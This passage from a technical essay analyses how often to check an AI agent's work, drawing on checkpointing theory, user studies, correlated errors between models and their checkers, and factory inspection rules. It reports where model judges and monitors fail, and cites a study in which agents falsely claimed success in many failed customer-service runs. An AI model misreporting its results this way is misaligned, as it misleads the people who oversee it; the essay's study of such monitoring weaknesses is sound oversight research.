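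The result depends on each check having a fixed cost. A program that compares the final state with a known answer fits this assumption. A language model that rereads every step in the segment doesn't, because its cost grows with the segment's length. If the cost is proportional to length, the best interval is one step, since waiting saves nothing on checks and makes each failure larger. If the cost is a fixed amount v plus η for each step covered, Zhao and colleagues show that the formula for k* still works with v/(1 + η) in place of c.

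Real checks also miss errors. Suppose the check flags only 80% of wrong segments and each check judges only the new steps. Checking every step then leaves 15% of runs wrong, checking every fourth step leaves 16% and checking only at the end leaves 20%. With a loss of 20 for a wrong run, the total costs are 34.2, 26.0 and 34.2 units, so checking every fourth step is still the best of the three options. This assumes the checker finds one bad step among sixteen as reliably as it judges a single step. A reviewer who misses more errors in long segments needs shorter segments.

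### The square-root rule in supercomputing

When c and p are both small, k* is approximately √(c/p), so quadrupling the cost of a check or dividing the error rate by four doubles the best interval. With the Astra values, the approximation gives 4.2 steps, close to the exact 3.8.

The rule comes from computer engineering, where long supercomputer calculations periodically save their state so that they can restart from the last saved copy, or checkpoint, after a failure. In 1974, J. W. Young published a formula for the time between saves, approximately √(2Cμ), where C is the time a save takes and μ is the mean time between failures. If the time between saves is T, saving takes up a fraction C/T of the running time, and failures waste about T/(2μ), because a failure occurs on average halfway through a period. The total loss is lowest when these two fractions are equal, which gives Young's formula.

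Young's formula applies to crashes, which are noticed immediately. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2018; first presented in 2013) studies errors that corrupt the data while the calculation continues, such as flipped bits in memory. An agent's situation after a bad edit is closer to this than to a crash. If the error is found only by a check at the end of the segment, the whole segment is lost instead of half of it. The waste from errors becomes T/μ, and the factor of 2 disappears from the square root. Replacing C with the cost of a check and μ with 1/p gives the rule for agents.

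Aupy and colleagues also considered errors that are detected only after a random delay, when the program uses the corrupted data. Recovery then requires a saved copy from before the error, and a machine can store only a few. They modelled a computer with 100,000 components, each failing once a century on average, so an error occurred somewhere about every 8.8 hours. The average delay before detection was a thirtieth of that, about 18 minutes, and the machine kept the last three copies.

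When a save took 10 minutes, the best interval was about 100 minutes, and the risk over ten days of work of an error being found only after all the good copies were gone was about 1 in 2,600. When a save took one minute, the best interval fell to less than 35 minutes and the risk rose to about one half, because the three copies covered a much shorter time. Reducing the risk to 1 in 10,000 required saves almost two hours apart, which raised the share of wasted time from under 10% to 15%. An agent that saves often but keeps only its last few states runs the same risk if its errors are found late.

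The remedy is to run a check immediately before saving, so that the saved copy is always good if the check is reliable. The two actions don't have to occur equally often:

- If saving takes much longer than checking, the best pattern has several checks for each save. An early check stops the machine from continuing with corrupted data.

- If checking takes much longer than saving, it can be better to save several times per check. With a 300-second check and a 60-second save, checking at every second save was best. The benefit was small even when a save took only 6 seconds, because after a failed check the machine has to test the saved copies to find a good one.

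The second case resembles a coding agent, which can save its files after every edit with almost no overhead. After a failed check, it can binary-search the segment for the last good state, as Aupy and colleagues suggest for supercomputers. With the Astra values, searching a failed four-step segment takes two more checks, or 1.7 units, and preserves an average of 1.4 correct steps, so it makes little difference. Searching a failed 16-step segment takes four checks, or 3.5 units, and preserves an average of 6.4 correct steps. Saving every step therefore makes long intervals less wasteful than T(k) implies.

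### Forecasts and results with GPT-6 Astra

Zhao and colleagues tested the formula on chains of arithmetic steps. In each step, the model multiplied a number by one constant, added a second constant and kept the last 16 digits. They estimated the error rate and the check cost on one set of chains, then made their predictions before running the model on new chains.

The first test counted each segment check as equivalent to 1, 4 or 16 model calls. The forecasts of how often the agent would have to repeat a segment were close for short segments and somewhat too high for long ones.

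| Steps between checks | Attempts per segment, forecast | Attempts per segment, measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.051 | 1.049 |
| 4 | 1.222 | 1.208 |
| 16 | 2.230 | 2.083 |

At a price of 1, the forecast cost of checking every fourth step was 24.4 and the measured cost was 24.2, with a 95% interval from 22.3 to 26.3. The best checking interval among those tested was 4 steps at a price of 1, 8 at a price of 4 and 16 at a price of 16, all as forecast. The match at a price of 16 is weak evidence, because the forecast costs of checking every 8 steps and every 16 steps are within 0.4% of each other.

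The second test compared ways of making a run reliable, including sampling, checks on each step and rollback. The selection rule, fixed in advance, was to pick the lowest-cost policy with at most a 10% chance of a wrong final answer. With the measured check cost of 0.874, the rule selected rollback with a check after every fourth step. On 100 new chains, that policy had the lowest cost of those that met the target. It gave one wrong answer and cost 25.2 units, as forecast, with an interval from 24.1 to 26.4.

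The plain formula gives 23.8 for the same interval, which is just outside that range. Since the forecast was also 25.2, bad luck on the new chains can't explain the gap. Uneven difficulty likely contributes to it. Error rates varied along the chains, and a model that included this variation predicted failures much better than one with a single average rate. Variation raises the number of retries. For example, if half the segments always pass and the other half pass 50% of the time, the average is 1.5 attempts per segment, compared with 1.33 if every segment passes 75% of the time.

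Uneven difficulty may not be the whole explanation, since the first test used the same interval and its result was close to the plain formula. The tournament must also have departed from the theorem in some other way, because one of the 100 chains ended with a wrong answer, which is impossible with a perfect check and unlimited retries. A limit on retries would produce that result.

A more serious limitation is that the program that checked the agent's work could also have replaced the agent. Every step was a multiplication and an addition with known constants, so the program could combine the constants for a whole segment and calculate the right answer directly. This made the check perfect, and Zhao and colleagues accordingly describe the tournament as a test of choosing a policy when such a check is available. The price of 0.874 came from a different kind of check, the model's own yes-or-no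 checks. The results support the arithmetic of retries and rollbacks, but they don't show that a reliable segment check is available at that price for ordinary work.

Zhao and colleagues prove limits on the expected cost for agents whose error rate varies. If the risk at every step, given that the earlier steps in the attempt were right, is between a lower and an upper value, the expected cost is between the values of T(k) for those two risks. With the Astra check price and a risk between 2% and 10%, checking every fourth step of a 16-step run has an expected cost of 21.1 to 29.7 units. The risk must also stay between the lower and upper values after every rollback. An agent that returns to the same state and repeats the same mistake violates this condition and could retry forever.

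### Adding a cheap check inside the segment

An owner with a cheap, imperfect check and an expensive, reliable one can use the cheap check on every step and the expensive one at intervals. Zhao and colleagues give an example with 1,020 steps and a 5% error probability. The cheap check costs 0.2 units, catches 99% of wrong steps and flags 5% of correct ones. The expensive check costs 2 units and is always correct.

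| Policy | Cost per step |
|---|---|
| Expensive check after every 5 steps | 1.81 |
| Two cheap checks on every step | 1.63 |
| One cheap check on every step, expensive check after every 51 | 1.41 |

The cheap check reduces the share of wrong steps from 5% to about 0.06%, so the interval between expensive checks can be ten times as long. Using both checks also gives a correct final result every time, while two cheap checks per step leave a small chance of an error. The best policy in this example is therefore to run the cheap check on every step and the expensive check on selected steps.

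The advantage depends on how accurate the cheap check is. A checker with the 80% hit rate in the date-parsing example needs the expensive check more often than one with a 99% hit rate.

### Placing checks when the risk varies

A fixed interval is sensible when the steps are alike. When their risks differ, each segment has its own cost, which is the cost of one attempt divided by the probability that the whole segment is right:

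segment cost = (length + c) / (probability that every step in the segment is right)

The problem is then to divide the run into segments with the lowest total cost. This is like finding the shortest route on a map, where each possible stopping point has a road to every later one and the length of each road is the cost of the segment between the two points. The best set of checks is the shortest route from the start to the end. A 12-step run has 78 such roads. The computer works backwards from the end to find the lowest-cost way to finish from each point, without comparing every possible set of checks. Factory engineers use the same kind of calculation to place inspection stations.

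Suppose a check costs 1 unit, steps 6 and 12 each have a 30% risk of error, and the other ten steps have a 1% risk.

| Checks placed after | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Steps 5, 6, 11 and 12 | 18.3 |
| Every third step | 19.9 |
| Every step | 25.9 |
| Step 12 only | 29.3 |

The shortest route puts a check before and after each of the two risky steps. The check after step 6 catches an error before the agent builds on it. The check after step 5 gives the agent a safe point to return to, even though the first five steps are very likely to be right. Without it, the agent would also lose five good steps every time step 6 failed. Removing either check lengthens the route by 1.35 units.

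Targeted placement saves 8% of the total compared with a check after every third step, and 20% of the overhead above the 12 steps. Targeting had a larger advantage when each error carried a separate loss and each check covered one step. Here, a check at a fixed interval still catches errors from a risky step a little earlier, so a badly placed check is only partly wasted.

In this example, the advantage also disappears if the owner is wrong by one position about where the risk is. If the owner expects the risky steps to be 5 and 11, the calculation puts checks after steps 4, 5, 10 and 12. With the true risks, that plan costs 20.5 units, which is more than checking every third step and ignoring differences in risk.

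### When a person does the checking

People don't usually discard a whole segment when they find an error. For *When Should Users Check?*, a paper at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) observed eight participants supervising commercial agents on five tasks, such as booking a hotel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Participants usually looked at the final result first. If it was wrong, they went through the steps from the beginning until they found the first error, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid everything from that point. Zhou and colleagues call this pattern confirm, diagnose, correct and redo.

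Their model calculates the expected time for each possible position of the next check. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i, and let V(i) be the lowest expected time needed from there. If the next check is at step j, the expected time is the sum of:

- the time to confirm the state at step j
- the probability that all the steps since i are right, multiplied by V(j)
- for each step m between i + 1 and j, the probability that the first error is at m, multiplied by the time to inspect steps i + 1 to m, correct step m and redo steps m to j, plus V(m − 1)

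The model includes the V(m − 1) term because the user has confirmed only the steps before the error, and the redone steps could be wrong again. It leaves out the time for the agent's first pass, which is the same for every schedule. The time to correct an error doesn't affect the choice of schedule either, because someone has to correct it no matter when it is found. As in the shortest-path calculation, the computer works backwards from the last step.

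Suppose confirming takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step 3 seconds and redoing one 10 seconds, as in one of their simulations. The user last confirmed step 4 and checks again at step 8, and the first error was at step 6. The user spends 10 seconds confirming and 6 seconds inspecting two steps, and the agent spends 30 seconds redoing three. Redoing all four steps since the last confirmation would have taken 40 seconds. If the user had waited until step 16, the agent would have spent 110 seconds redoing 11 steps.

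Because diagnosis preserves the good steps, the model needs fewer checks than T(k) when errors are rare. For a 16-step task with each step 99% reliable, it places a confirmation only at the end, whereas T(k) adds a check halfway through if a check takes as much work as a step. When each step is at most 70% reliable, the model places a check after almost every step. When Zhou and colleagues put four steps with a 25% error probability in the middle of a more reliable run, the model concentrated the checks there.

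To test the model, the researchers asked 48 people from a university community to supervise a simulated agent on three kinds of task. They fixed the agent's speed and planted errors based on real agents' failures, so that only the timing of the checks differed. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with the model's checks and once confirming only at the end, and the error was at the same step both times. The confirmation and inspection times came from a pilot study with ten people, and the researchers updated them after every five to ten participants. The table gives the other inputs and the results.

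| Task | Steps | Reliability of each step | Time to redo a step | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 20 seconds | 17.4% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 10 seconds | 7.5% |
| Overcooked, a cooking game | 16 | 93% | 10 seconds | 15.6% |

Averaged over the three tasks, the model's checks reduced completion time from 265 to 229 seconds, a saving of 13.5%. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred them to confirming at the end. The saving was about 29% when the error came early in the task and 2% when it came in the middle. When the error came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5% longer.

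The paired trials all contained an error. At the reliabilities in the table, about a third of runs would contain no errors, and the extra checks would only add time to those runs. The saving in ordinary use could therefore be smaller than 13.5%. Real runs can also contain several errors, which would make confirming only at the end slower than it was in the experiment.

Users spent 38% less time on each confirmation with the model's checks because they had to consider only the most recent steps. A check therefore takes users longer as the segment grows, which favours shorter intervals than a fixed c would suggest. The model also assumes that users find every error. In the first study with eight participants, users missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials, partly because it wasn't always clear what counted as wrong.

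The experiment compared the model's schedule only with confirming at the end. Zhou and colleagues chose that baseline because most current agents work that way, and to limit the number of conditions. They didn't test confirming every step, checking at a fixed interval or following a simple rule such as "check once, early". The results therefore show that some intermediate checks saved time in these tasks, but not that people need a model to place them.

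Zhou and colleagues used a simulation to compare their schedule with checks placed at random, varying the average number of checks from about one per task to one per step, with 5,000 runs for each setting. Tasks took longer with very few or very many checks. The model's schedule was only slightly faster than the best random one, which had the same number of checks, so most of the benefit in this simulation came from choosing the right number. The simulation shares the model's assumptions, so it doesn't test them. It also gave every step in a task the same reliability, which leaves little to gain from placing checks carefully.

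## Errors that are correlated

Suppose the agent fixing the date parser misreads the bug report and assumes that dates begin with the day, when they actually begin with the month. It will probably repeat the mistake in several edits. A second model that reads the report the same way will approve those edits, and a gate that relies on the agent's confidence will leave them unchecked because that confidence is high. Errors can therefore be correlated across steps, between the agent and its checker, and between the agent and the gate, and each kind of correlation changes the best policy differently.

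### Errors that cluster in a run

The 20-step example gives every step a 5% risk, but an owner rarely knows the error rate of a particular run. Some runs go well from start to finish and others go badly throughout. A Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe this uncertainty. Its two parameters, here 0.5 and 9.5, work like a record of past steps, as if the owner had already seen half a wrong step and nine and a half correct ones. Each checked step adds to the record:

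expected error rate = (0.5 + wrong steps found) / (10 + steps checked)

The error rate starts at 5%, as before. About a third of runs have a true rate below 1%, and about one in eight has a rate above 12%. The correlation between errors at any two steps of a run is 1/(0.5 + 9.5 + 1), or 0.09. Even with this small correlation, 56% of runs contain no wrong step, compared with 36% when errors are independent. The other 44% contain an average of 2.3 wrong steps.

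After three clean checks, the expected error rate falls to 0.5/13, or 3.8%. This is just below the example checker's break-even value of 3.9%, so the next check loses money when judged by itself. If the first check finds an error instead, the expected rate rises to 1.5/11, or 13.6%, and checking is worthwhile for the rest of the run, even if every later check is clean.

An owner who stops after three clean checks stops too early, because each check also gives information about the unchecked steps. The fourth check loses 0.01 units on its own step, but it has a 3.8% chance of finding an error, which would raise the expected error rate to 10.7% and make each of the 16 remaining checks worth about 1.04 units. That possibility is worth 0.64 units on average, far more than the loss. Working backwards from the last step shows that the best rule is to stop only after nine clean checks in a row from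 the start.

| Policy | Expected gain over 20 steps |
|---|---|
| Check every step | 3.3 |
| Stop after three clean checks, otherwise check every step | 3.5 |
| Stop after nine clean checks, otherwise check every step | 4.8 |

As before, the gain from checking every step depends only on the average error rate. The other policies do better because they use early checks to tell good runs from bad ones. Early checks are most useful for this because their results apply to more of the remaining steps.

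These figures are somewhat optimistic because the formula for the expected rate assumes every verdict is correct. The example checker makes mistakes, so its verdicts are weaker evidence. Three passes lower the expected rate only to 4.1%, and it takes a fourth to bring it below break-even. A flag raises the expected rate to 7.2% instead of 13.6%, unless someone confirms that the step was wrong.

The rule also assumes that a run's error rate stays constant. If the agent starts making more errors once its history grows long, nine clean checks at the start give false reassurance. An owner might therefore save a few checks for later steps, much as Harold Dodge's sampling plan for factory lines keeps inspecting a fraction of items after a clean streak.

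If a single error ruins the whole run, clustering of errors lowers the chance of a ruined run from 64% to 44%. With a loss of 20 units for a ruined run, the expected loss without checks falls from 12.8 to 8.8, so checks can prevent less loss.

### Errors that the checker cannot see

A checker has a shared blind spot when it can't detect some kinds of error that the agent makes. Suppose the checker can't detect 20% of the agent's errors and catches the rest 90% of the time. One check catches 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of all errors. Repeating the check can only catch more of the detectable errors, so no number of repeats can catch more than 80% of the total.

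The table compares this with what an owner would expect from a 72% hit rate if each repeat missed errors independently. The last column assumes that the agent restarts a step whenever any check flags it, that p = 5%, and that each check independently raises a false alarm on 10% of correct drafts.

| Checks | Errors caught if misses were independent | Errors actually caught | Accepted steps that are wrong |
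|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 92.2% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 97.8% | 79.9% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 99.4% | 80.0% | 1.6% |

The third check makes the accepted work slightly worse. Invisible errors pass every time, while each additional check rejects another tenth of the correct drafts, so invisible errors make up a growing share of the accepted work. In the earlier calculation, three independent checks cut accepted errors to 0.06%.

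The blind spot also makes a second check worthwhile on fewer steps. If false alarms are ignored, a first check is worthwhile on steps with an error probability above 3.7%. A second would be worthwhile above 12% if misses were independent, but the blind spot raises that threshold to 29%.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) gives a general theory of this effect. In its model, each error has its own probability of getting past a check. The errors that survive several checks are mainly the ones that were always likely to pass, so each further check removes a smaller share of them. In one example, half of the answers are initially right, a single check catches 70% of errors, and two verdicts on the same error have a correlation of 0.3. If the checks were independent, 99.8% of accepted answers would be right after five checks. With the correlation, only 95.3%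 are right, so the failure rate is about 20 times as high.

False alarms can turn this slow improvement into a decline. In another of Han's examples, a check accepts on average 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. A single check clearly helps, but the share of accepted answers that are correct peaks at 79% after five checks and falls to 62% after 20.

Han tested the theory only on simulated data, but the simulations show what an owner could learn from a real checker's logs. Two verdicts on each of 4,000 known errors gave an estimated correlation of 0.27, close to the true value of 0.30. Finding the ceiling took far more data. With fewer than 50 verdicts per error, Han could barely distinguish a checker that always missed 10% of errors from one that missed those errors 97% of the time. An owner can therefore learn from a few verdicts per error that repeated checks are losing value,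 but not exactly where the gains will end.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

A checker misses more of an agent's errors when the two tend to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. It used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions from one public leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, averaged across pairs of models. If they had picked wrong answers at random, the rates would have been 13% and 33%.

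Correlation matters most for a checker that works out its own answer and compares it with the agent's. Such a checker passes a wrong answer only if it gives the same wrong answer itself. If it also failed on half of the questions the agent got wrong, and gave the agent's answer in 60% of those cases, it would pass 30% of the agent's errors.

More accurate pairs of models agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company, size and design. Models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more on the first leaderboard and 2 points more on the second. So choosing a checker from another company helps, but the errors are still far from independent. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated relationship, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

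Similar mistakes also affect models that judge written answers without a reference solution. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judge models mark the free-text answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions. They separately measured how similar each judge was to each model, using multiple-choice versions of the questions. Their measure compares two models' rate of agreement to the rate expected of independent models with the same accuracy. It is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree.

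Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this is legitimate, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. After Goel and colleagues allowed for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%.

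Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. All of this evidence is correlational, and most of it comes from multiple-choice tests of outdated models.

Evidence from 2026 shows what the correlations do to a group of checkers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 pairs was the majority opinion of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

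9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Independent models with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, so an owner would be wrong to treat unanimous approval as near certainty. Five models were already equivalent to only about two independent votes, and in Kohli's test no way of weighting the votes recovered more than 11% of the shortfall. Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, because the sample deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed.

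The average correlation between pairs of checkers doesn't determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three checkers each miss half of the agent's errors, and any two of them miss errors independently. All three together might miss a quarter of the errors or none, and the data on pairs would look the same. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves a general version of this and measures the gap on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed on 5.2% of the problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted about 2.1%. The 5.2% figure is based on only 17 problems, and its 95% interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%.

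Chen's result concerns producing a right answer, which may be harder than noticing a wrong one. A checker could object to a wrong solution even when no model in the pool can solve the problem. Redoing the step with any of those models would fail too, so the agent would have to ask a person or abandon the step. Correlated errors can therefore reduce the value of a check by making repairs less likely to succeed, as well as by lowering the hit rate.

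### When the agent improves and the checker stays the same

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts. A small model solved school mathematics problems, and a second model judged whether each solution was right without seeing the correct answer. With GPT-4o mini as the checker, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 12% for a solver with half a billion parameters to 55% for one with 14 billion. The shares for the three largest solvers were statistically indistinguishable.

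A checker may miss more of a stronger solver's errors because they are harder for anyone to spot, rather than because the two share blind spots. The effect on the policy is the same. If the hit rate falls from 0.88 to 0.45 and the other values in the date-parsing example stay the same, p* rises from 3.6% to 6.9%. A better agent also makes fewer errors, so an owner who upgrades the agent and keeps the checker may find that some checks are no longer worthwhile.

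A stronger checker misses fewer of the solver's errors. On harder mathematics problems, where the solver was wrong 39% of the time, GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers and GPT-4.1 accepted about 5%. GPT-4.1 flagged 46% of all answers, and Rajput and colleagues conclude that the owner pays for the strong model on almost half the questions, which defeats the purpose of using a weak one. But most of the flagged answers were wrong. The figures imply that GPT-4.1 flagged roughly 15% of correct answers, so the high cost comes mainly from the solver's frequent errors.

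### A weaker checker with different blind spots

In the example with the 20% blind spot, one check leaves 28 of every 100 errors. Twenty of these are invisible to the checker, and eight are visible ones it missed. A repeat catches 7.2 of the 28. If the owner instead used a different checker that catches only half of all errors but misses them independently of the first, it would catch 14 of the 28, about twice as many as the repeat. This would raise the total caught from 72% to 86%, which is more than any number of repeats could reach.

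The weaker checker beats the repeat if it catches more than 7.2 of the 28 errors that got past the first checker, or 26%. It doesn't need to be fully independent to do this. If it misses half of the errors that the first checker can't detect, and catches half of the rest, it still catches 9 of the 28. It does need a reasonable false-alarm rate, because its advantage over a repeat is about 0.065 units on an average step, and a false-alarm rate 7 percentage points higher would cancel that.

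The measurements suggest that using models from different companies does little to make their errors independent. Han recommends checkers that use different evidence, such as tools or outside sources of truth. For example, a short program that runs the date parser on 29 February catches few kinds of error, but it catches a leap-day bug even if every model that reads the code misses it.

### Errors that the gate skips

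A gate can fail in a similar way by skipping the steps where the agent is confidently wrong. The run with 4 steps at 21% risk and 16 at 1% shows how much of the gain from targeting survives. On average it contains one wrong step. If the agent checks K steps, and those steps contain a share q of the errors, then:

gain = 15.3q − 0.6K

When the gate selects the four risky steps, q is 0.84 and the gain is 10.5 units. If some of those errors instead occur at steps where the agent is confident, the gate skips those steps. The total number of errors stays the same, and the gate still selects four steps.

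| Share of the risky steps' errors that move to skipped steps | Gain from targeted checking | Gain from checking every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.5 | 3.3 |
| 25% | 7.2 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 75% | 0.8 | 3.3 |

Targeting is better than checking everything until about 56% of those errors have moved, when the average risk of the 16 skipped steps reaches the break-even value of 3.9%. In general, an owner who can estimate the error rate among skipped steps can compare it with p* to tell whether the gate is still useful.

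If the full checker can't detect an error, the gate does no additional harm by letting that step through unchecked. The errors that matter for the gate are those the agent is sure about and the full check would catch.

### Confident failures and model judges

Agents often report success when they have failed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 customer-service runs by eight model families on tau2-bench, a benchmark that compares the final state of a database with what the task required. In 616 of the 1,730 failed runs, the agent's last message claimed to have done something that it hadn't. These false successes made up 45–48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system. Only one setting had this second check, so the difference may have another cause.

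Five model judges read about 300 of the runs under several prompts. None had an AUROC above 0.65 for telling false successes from real ones, even when given the full task specification. They rated runs that ended in confident language as more complete, whatever the outcome. The best result, 0.64, came from a judge that didn't see the agent's final message. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen.

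Advani also compares the two at equal review budgets. If a person can review 10% of runs, the classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge finds 13%. Advani gives the share of flags that were correct as 50% for the classifier and 58% for the judge, but these figures can't both hold for the same mix of runs. When two detectors flag the same number of runs, the one that finds more false successes must also have a higher share of correct flags.

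The classifier's figures fit the full set of successful and falsely successful runs, in which about 7% are false successes. The judge's figures fit the small sample used to test the judges, in which nearly half are false successes. Checking 10% of the runs in that sample could find only about a fifth of the false successes, even with a perfect judge. Correcting for the difference in false-success rates still doesn't favour the judge, which flagged 13% of false successes and about 8% of real successes. At those rates, only about one flag in nine would be right in the full set.

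The results support only the conclusion that a classifier trained on labelled runs can beat a general model judge at picking whole runs for a person to review. Advani didn't test the detection of individual wrong steps or measure what happens when an agent acts on the flags. When the classifier was trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse, its AUROC was at most 0.70, although adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each type from the new setting raised it to about 0.8. In a preliminary test, rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdicts of both judges and classifiers in 20–25% of cases.

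### Checking a few steps at random

The owner can't estimate the error rate among skipped steps without checking some of them. If people look only at flagged steps, every error they find is one the checker flagged, so the checker appears to catch 100% of errors, however many it misses. Medical researchers call this verification bias.

Suppose the agent checks the four risky steps and one of the other 16, picked at random. On a truly safe step, the random check loses about 0.45 units, or 4% of the gain from targeting. It rarely catches an error, but it tests the gate's estimate that the skipped steps each have a 1% risk. Over 100 runs, the random checks would include about one wrong step if the gate were right, and about five if the true risk were 5%. The random checks in Selective Strong Verification serve the same purpose.

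The owner must weight each result by how likely the agent was to check that step. The five checked steps contain an average of 0.85 errors, so pooling them gives an error rate of 17%. Counting each random check 16 times, because it stands for 16 steps, gives the correct average of 5%. The same weights give unbiased estimates of h and f.

Random checks can do this only if the verdicts come from something better than the checker being tested, such as a person or a test with known answers. Rajput and colleagues repeatedly retrained a small model on the stronger model's corrections of answers that the checker had rejected. Judged by the checker, the error rate of the answers delivered to users stayed near 3%, but the true rate, measured against the correct answers, was between 14% and 32%. The retraining was making the small model worse, and no measure that relied on the checker showed it.

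A simulation in the same paper suggests that retraining on the checker's rejections would leave errors behind even if the retraining worked. Errors that the checker accepted never entered the training data, so the rate of delivered errors fell from 33% to 25% and stopped there. Checking 40% of items at random against the truth, and adding the errors found to the training data, lowered the rate only to 22%, because most of those checks fell on items where the checker was already reliable. Random checks are therefore better for measuring errors than for removing them. Using four checkers with different blind spots lowered the rate to 14%, but required four times as much checking.

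Measuring h accurately takes many labels because errors are rare. With a 5% error rate, 2,000 random steps contain about 100 wrong ones, enough to estimate a hit rate of 80% to within about 8 percentage points. An owner can reduce the number of labels needed by checking suspicious steps more often than others, as long as every step has some chance of being checked and the weights used in the estimate reflect those chances.

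## Inspection rules from quality control

By the 1940s, statisticians had published rules for deciding whether a factory should inspect all, some or none of its items. The quantities in those rules have close counterparts in an agent's run.

| In a factory | In an agent's run |
|---|---|
| One part or item | One step |
| Share of items that are defective | Error probability, p |
| Cost of inspecting one item | Check cost, c |
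| Cost of a defective item that reaches assembly or a customer | Error loss, L |
| Replacing or repairing a defective item | Redoing a step, or a rollback |
| Inspector who passes bad items and rejects good ones | Hit rate below 1, false-alarm rate above 0 |
| Stage of a production line | Kind of step that occurs in every run, such as the final edit |

### Deming's all-or-none rule

W. Edwards Deming's *Out of the Crisis* (1986) gives the simplest rule. A manufacturer buys parts and builds them into a product. It can inspect each part on arrival at a cost of k1, or install the parts without inspection and pay k2 to take apart, repair and retest the product whenever a part turns out to be defective. Deming advises inspecting every part if the share of defective parts is above k1/k2 and none if it is below.

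SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) compares the average cost of inspecting a part with that of installing it uninspected. Let p be the probability that a part is defective, k1 the cost of inspecting it, k the cost of finding a replacement, and k2 the cost of installing a defective part, excluding the replacement. Inspecting a part costs k1 + pk on average, and installing it without inspection costs p(k2 + k). The pk terms cancel, so inspection is worthwhile when pk2 is greater than k1. With c = k1, L = k2 + k and r = k, this is the break-even formula for a checker that makes no mistakes.

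The formula also shows why inspecting half of the parts is never better than both inspecting all of them and inspecting none. If the parts are indistinguishable and have the same p, each inspection has the same expected gain, so the manufacturer should inspect every part if that gain is positive and none if it is negative.

In one of Deming's examples, a television maker paid $0.30 to test each integrated circuit and would have paid $30 to repair a set with a bad one. The break-even defect rate, above which testing saves money, was 1%, but only 0.015% of the circuits were defective. Testing all of them wasted almost $0.30 per circuit, or nearly $18 on each television with 60 circuits. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25 or pay an average of $500 to correct a mistake later. The break-even rate was one mistake in 2,000 transactions and the actual rate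 was one in 1,000, so checking every transaction saved an average of $0.25 each.

The store's problem resembles that of checking an agent that rarely makes a serious mistake. It also shows how hard it can be to estimate p well enough to decide whether to inspect. A sample of 10,000 transactions would contain about ten mistakes at the actual rate and five at the break-even rate, and chance alone could easily produce either number.

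The rule has several conditions:

- The manufacturer tests the finished product before it leaves, and the product fails exactly when the part is defective.
- A supply of replacement parts is available.
- The process is stable, or "in statistical control". Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, define this as a constant probability that an item is defective, with the items independent of one another.

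If the defect rate p varies but always stays below the break-even value k1/k2, inspecting nothing is still best, and if p always stays above it, inspecting everything is still best. A manufacturer therefore needs to know the range of p, and the rule gives no answer when that range includes k1/k2.

A manufacturer that has decided against inspection must still inspect a few parts occasionally to confirm that the supplier's process remains stable. For the same reason, an agent's owner needs to randomly check some of the steps that would otherwise go unchecked.

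Puntel (1995), in *Sampling Plan for Incoming Material Inspection at Sanden*, studied a maker of car air-conditioning compressors and doubted that companies often have the numbers the rule requires. Estimating k2 takes data from several departments, and two analysts who include slightly different costs can reach opposite answers. An analyst without good data tends to overestimate k2, so inspecting everything becomes the usual practice. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, accepts the logic of the rule but notes that the largest part of the cost is often damage to the company's reputation, which is hard to quantify. Owners of agents have the same trouble estimating L and are also tempted to set it too high.

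Deming hoped that manufacturers would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting. Papadakis analysed several factory cases and found that inspecting everything had saved money wherever the rule recommended it. But in several of those cases the processes never improved as Deming had hoped, and full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

### Mood's theorem

Many manufacturers inspect a sample from each delivery and use the result to accept or reject the rest. Deming objected to this practice on the basis of a theorem Alexander Mood published in 1943. As Puntel summarises it, the number of defective items in a sample is independent of the number in the rest of the lot.

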